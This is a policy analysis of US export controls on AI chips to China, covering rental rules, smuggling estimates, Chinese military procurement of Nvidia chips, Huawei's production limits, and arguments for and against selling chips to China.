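Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Nvidia has an interest in warning them because, if a data center breaks the rule, investigators will ask what its chip supplier knew.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the rule's choice of countries, the cost of compliance and whether BIS can enforce it. The doubt about enforcement is the most serious. An investigator can count servers in a warehouse, but a rented server looks the same whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. A Chinese company could set up a Singapore firm with a local director, pay from a local bank and connect through a local network. BIS took 17 months after an inspection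 to list Megaspeed, and it will now have to police customers it can't see by visiting a building.

But operators are likely to notice large customers because they bill them. At $3 an hour per chip, for example, someone who rents 333 B200s for a year pays nearly $9 million. If that customer is a six-month-old company with no website, the operator has reason to be suspicious. Operators also keep login records, payment records and contracts, which investigators can demand after the fact if the local government cooperates. The rule should work fairly well against companies that care about their future supply of Nvidia chips, but it will do much less to stop an operator that has decided to cheat.

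The recommender exemption makes cheating easier. A social media company may use the same rented chips to recommend videos at one time and train a language model at another. The operator could demand a written promise or look at how the chips exchange data, but many customers won't let an operator inspect their software. As it stands, the exemption is probably the first thing a lawyer for a Chinese internet company would look at. BIS could narrow it by requiring customers to keep their recommendation work on separate machines.

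The cost of compliance is also a fair objection, especially for small operators. A company with 50 servers now has to trace who owns its customers, even if none of them is Chinese, and BIS hasn't settled whether a firm can have more than one ultimate parent. Large cloud companies already have staff to do this tracing. The threshold does spare the smallest operators, because one with 41 or fewer B200 servers and no links to other sites can't cross it, whoever its customers are.

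Another objection is that Chinese customers will turn to Chinese suppliers. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is still paying for American technology and writing software for it. If BIS drives that company away, its money may go to Huawei, and the data center may switch to Huawei too. That would be a real loss for an administration that says it wants the world to adopt American technology. But customers can only switch if Chinese suppliers have enough good chips, and if they did, those customers would have been less keen to rent Nvidia's. Beijing is already pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips by holding back H200 imports, so the rule is only one of several pressures to switch.

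Chinese AI companies seem to have taken the prospect of a ban seriously. A week before the rule took effect, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that they were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad. The rush suggests they did not expect domestic chips to be an adequate replacement soon. Some of the largest contracts may therefore date from just before November 19, and BIS will have to decide whether to license them.

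### Bills on remote access

The Chinese companies were worried about a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) so that BIS could control remote access to a chip directly, as it does exports. The House passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up. The House has since passed the bill again, and Morales described a bill as pending in the Senate when the rule came out.

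The rule achieves much of what the bill's supporters wanted, but it relies on an indirect legal argument. BIS has to say that an operator "transfers" a chip by renting it to a new customer. That fits the EAR's definition, which includes a change of use within a country, but it is hard to reconcile with 17 years of official advice that renting wasn't an export. A company facing a fine could ask a court to choose between the definition and the advice. That challenge would be much weaker if Congress gave BIS explicit power over remote access, and BIS could then also regulate Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

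A law would also be harder to undo than a rule. BIS issued this rule without first asking for comments and could suspend it just as quickly, as it suspended the Affiliates Rule during the trade truce with China. The bill wouldn't fully prevent that, because it would give BIS a power without requiring the agency to use it. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, about two weeks after the current Congress ends.

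## Do the controls hold back China's military and its AI?

Export controls have left Chinese AI companies with far less computing power than their American rivals, although the best Chinese models are only months behind. The controls have not kept American chips from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which seems to need few of them. It is much harder to tell whether the companies' shortage also weakens the PLA, and most of the military case for the controls depends on whether it does.

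### What the Chinese army asks for

The best public evidence comes from the PLA's own tenders, which it posts online to attract suppliers. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on over 3,800 purchasing records from the PLA and other Chinese government bodies from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them, about one in seven, name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records and its successor, the H100, in 58. The A800 and H800, slower versions Nvidia made to comply with the first controls, appear in 70 and 17.

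The buyers include the Rocket Force, which runs China's missiles, and the Cyberspace Force. In January 2024 a cyber unit asked for A100-class servers that could run a well-known password-cracking program. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015.

Some of these purchases were probably legal, because BIS didn't restrict the A100 until October 2022 or the A800 until a year later. A tender also shows only what a unit wanted to buy, and some units didn't get the chips they sought. WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages, along with shell companies that switched from trading food to selling AI chips on the same day. It concludes that the controls made chips harder and more expensive for the army to get but didn't end its access to them.

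Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar view from a different collection. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the requests with keyword searches and language models, then read a large subset. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The collection excludes classified requests, so it may miss the most important projects.

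Two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, later described individual PLA requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to help model how objects look to radar and infrared sensors. Another request, from July 2024, was for time on a supercomputer with A100s or older Nvidia chips, so the army was trying to rent computing power as well as buy chips.

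The hundreds of requests in the CSET collection show that parts of the PLA want American chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them, and he could be right about the most sensitive systems, since many tenders demand domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick also say they can't tell from their documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

The known quantities are small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes, most with ties to the government and defense industry, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Even the $55 million contract would cover only about 1,100 H100s at $50,000 each, the price in a smuggling case described in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

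Smugglers bring hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so an army laboratory can find sixteen of them. Better enforcement would raise the price and the risk, but it probably couldn't stop purchases this small.

### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from known cases. The most detailed study is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. It measures chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match their computing speed. An H200 counts as one because it is as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory.

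Epoch AI made two estimates. The first began with about 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and reporters say went missing or left for China. The researchers lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. They assumed that about a quarter of the trade had been discovered, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of 530,000.

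The second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by their sales. For 2024 the researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median was 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide partly because the assumption that a quarter of cases come to light draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to spot. The estimate also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which make up about 90 percent of the alleged total. Nvidia couldn't find some 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in a 2025 audit but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed,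 and export controls?*). Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

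Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Two countries' trade figures rarely match, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that the servers moving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers fetch. They estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone, so the flow may have grown since Epoch AI's estimate.

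The median estimate of smuggled AI computing power is about a third of China's total but only 3 percent of the world's. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, compares a figure of 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers.

### China's share of the world's computing power

China has between 5 and 13 percent of the world's AI computing power, depending on what is counted. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. About 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in China and 72 percent is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which includes Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's share at about an eighth by adding smuggled chips and chips that Chinese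 companies rent abroad.

The controls don't explain all of this gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, by Epoch AI's count, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. They may earn less partly because they lack the chips to serve more customers. The price of smuggled chips is better evidence that the controls limit China's supply. Buyers in China may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which they wouldn't do if they could get enough chips legally.

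Beijing has caused some of the shortage since late 2025 by holding back licensed H200s. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 output against Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip, on average | 0.6 | 3.9 |
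| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much work, so on paper its total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature, although Huawei connects large numbers of chips well, which helps with some kinds of work.

The tightest limit on Huawei's chip production is currently high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks from abroad before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Huawei should use up its share this year. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips for 2026 contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had no other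 supply of this memory.

### Machines from the Netherlands and Japan

Huawei's other problem is manufacturing, where Washington depends on its allies. A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, uses older machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. SMIC can still print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error.

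SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Huawei could make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, but larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. A common approximation is:

share of working pieces = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

If a factory averages 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26 percent of pieces would work at 665 square millimeters, the size used in Huawei's main 2025 chip. About 45 percent would work at 400 square millimeters, the size used in its 2026 chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the pieces smaller so that more of them would work, even though that reduced computing power.

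American companies make many of the other machines in a chip factory, but Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make competing ones. If Washington acted alone, Chinese factories could switch suppliers, a weakness Congress noted in ECRA. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan has required licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including machines that clean, coat and etch silicon wafers. The Netherlands began licensing ASML's better 193-nanometer machines in September 2023 and has since added older models and some measuring equipment.

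American officials want stricter controls, since Chinese factories can still get many older machines and engineers can maintain the advanced ones the factories already own. In December 2024 BIS extended American controls to some equipment made abroad but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The MATCH Act, one of the bills that Nanos and colleagues expect to follow the November rule, would press allies to align their limits with American ones.

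Both governments have reasons to resist because their companies earn a great deal in China and Beijing can retaliate by withholding minerals. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the West can keep its lead only by pooling allied demand and production, and a government that feels bullied over its best exporter is less likely to join in. Abby Warren's promise to work with international partners would probably matter more here than in any other part of her job.

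Slow negotiations have a cost too. The memory stockpile shows what Chinese companies do when they see a control coming.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge to less computing power in training. These admissions deserve some weight because Chinese companies are under political pressure to praise domestic technology.

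DeepSeek's experience with Huawei is evidence that the controls hold back China's AI. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the attempt delayed the model. CNAS found that Chinese companies had trained only two of China's notable models on Chinese chips by 2025.

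Domestic chips have improved since then. DeepSeek optimized its April 2026 model, V4, for Huawei's hardware. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) concludes that Chinese labs work close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints". In *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured a gap that large.

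A lag of a few months is surprisingly short given China's shortage of computing power. New AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, a country with a sixth of America's computing power is about two years behind on hardware. Chinese companies must be making up more than a year of that gap in other ways. They write efficient software, learn from published research, and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, often an American model.

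This is the strongest evidence against the simple view that fewer chips mean worse models. But catching up takes fewer resources than leading, and a company that relies on distillation needs a better model to copy. Rankings of the best models also don't measure how many people can use them. A Chinese company with a model nearly as good as Claude or GPT might have enough chips to serve only a fraction as many customers.

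The coming year won't settle the matter either. Parekh describes how Washington and the American labs moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time in November 2026. If Chinese models do fall nine months behind, it will be very hard to tell which of these three efforts was responsible.

### Does a slower DeepSeek mean a weaker army?

The PLA gets much of its AI from commercial companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from about six months of 2025 calling for tools based on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick describe one for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and another for a cyber training ground with "intelligent attack" functions. They argue that companies, rather than the government, build China's best models, so limits that slow the companies will eventually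 slow the PLA.

The argument is plausible, but the requests suggest that the effect is modest so far. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, both far smaller than the best models of the time. DeepSeek-70B is probably a version that DeepSeek built on Llama, a free model from the American company Meta. If so, the most useful American technology in the project was a download that chip controls don't cover.

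An army still experimenting with small models would lose little if the best Chinese model came out nine months later. It has to connect the software to its sensors, test it and persuade officers to trust it, and any of these can take longer than nine months. The PLA hopes AI will compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, Probasco and colleagues note, but those officers still have to decide when to trust it.

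Cyber operations are the most likely exception. A model that finds software flaws a few months before the other side's model can do real damage in those months. An attacker with more chips can also run more copies of the model at once. The number of chips would matter too in a war in which thousands of drones and sensors produced more data than analysts could read. In these cases the shortage of chips could hurt China's military directly, even if it had an excellent model.

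No public study has measured how much the controls hold back China's military and its AI. That would require comparing the PLA with a hypothetical PLA whose suppliers had all the chips they wanted, and the documents that might help are secret. CSET's researchers say that easier access to chips would "likely" strengthen China's military AI, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### The case for selling

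Supporters of selling chips to China, the best known of whom is Jensen Huang, say that sales pay for American research, keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and leave Huawei with fewer customers. Under Secretary Kessler defended the H200 decision on similar grounds.

The first argument is weak at present. Nvidia's sales in China were about 9 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2026, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). More importantly, the company can sell nearly everything it makes to someone else. IFP, a Washington think tank on innovation policy, reports that when Nvidia paused H200 production for China in March 2026, it moved the capacity to newer chips for American customers. Refusing to sell to China therefore costs Nvidia little while chips are in short supply, though it would cost a lot in a slump.

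A better argument against the controls is that they reduce China's dependence on Nvidia. Programmers who have spent years with Nvidia's software are reluctant to leave it, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it. Controls push the labs toward Huawei, whose engineers use their complaints to improve its products. Mills reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers reached 41 percent. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

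That could mean that denying China American chips builds a rival, or that Beijing was building one anyway. Huawei first released its AI chip software in 2018, four years before the first American controls on AI chips. When Washington did offer H200 chips, Beijing held most of them back. The United States can't make Chinese companies depend on American chips if their own government won't let them buy many.

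Huawei can't get enough memory or make dense enough chips, so extra demand does little to raise its output in the next few years, though the profits may help later. Someone who accepts the dependence argument could therefore support selling chips to China while still refusing it the machines to make its own. That has roughly been American policy since January 2026.

### The case for denial

Advocates of denial say that computing power is the one ingredient of AI that China can't produce enough of, so the United States shouldn't supply it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always about AI rather than semiconductors. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert, is among the firmest advocates. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, even on assumptions that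 favor Huawei.

The production figures support him, and they also show how much the H200 licenses could matter. If the 879,000 chips that BIS approved in six months were all H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. They would roughly double Chinese companies' new supply without any improvement by Huawei.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* sets out a more urgent version of the argument, made by Anthropic. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If they soon do so without people, the country with the most computing power might gain a lead that nobody could close, and it could slow down for safety without risking its lead only if its rival were slower still. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others reply that this is another step in the ordinary development of AI. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes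 with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants to supply them. Evidence from chip factories and army tenders can't settle a disagreement about what future models will do.

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, has estimated how export controls would affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the American advantage would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to between three and five times in 2030. If it enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licenses, the advantage in 2027 would be twelve times instead of six, and by 2030 it could be either seventeen times or five.

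The last two numbers differ because of how many chips China makes itself. The United States would have the same fivefold advantage in 2030 if it enforced the controls strictly and China's chip industry was strong, or if it allowed the rentals and China's factories struggled. Strict chip controls would give the United States a large lead for a few years, but how long it lasted would depend heavily on memory and lithography, and on whether the Dutch and Japanese governments kept blocking sales of the machines.
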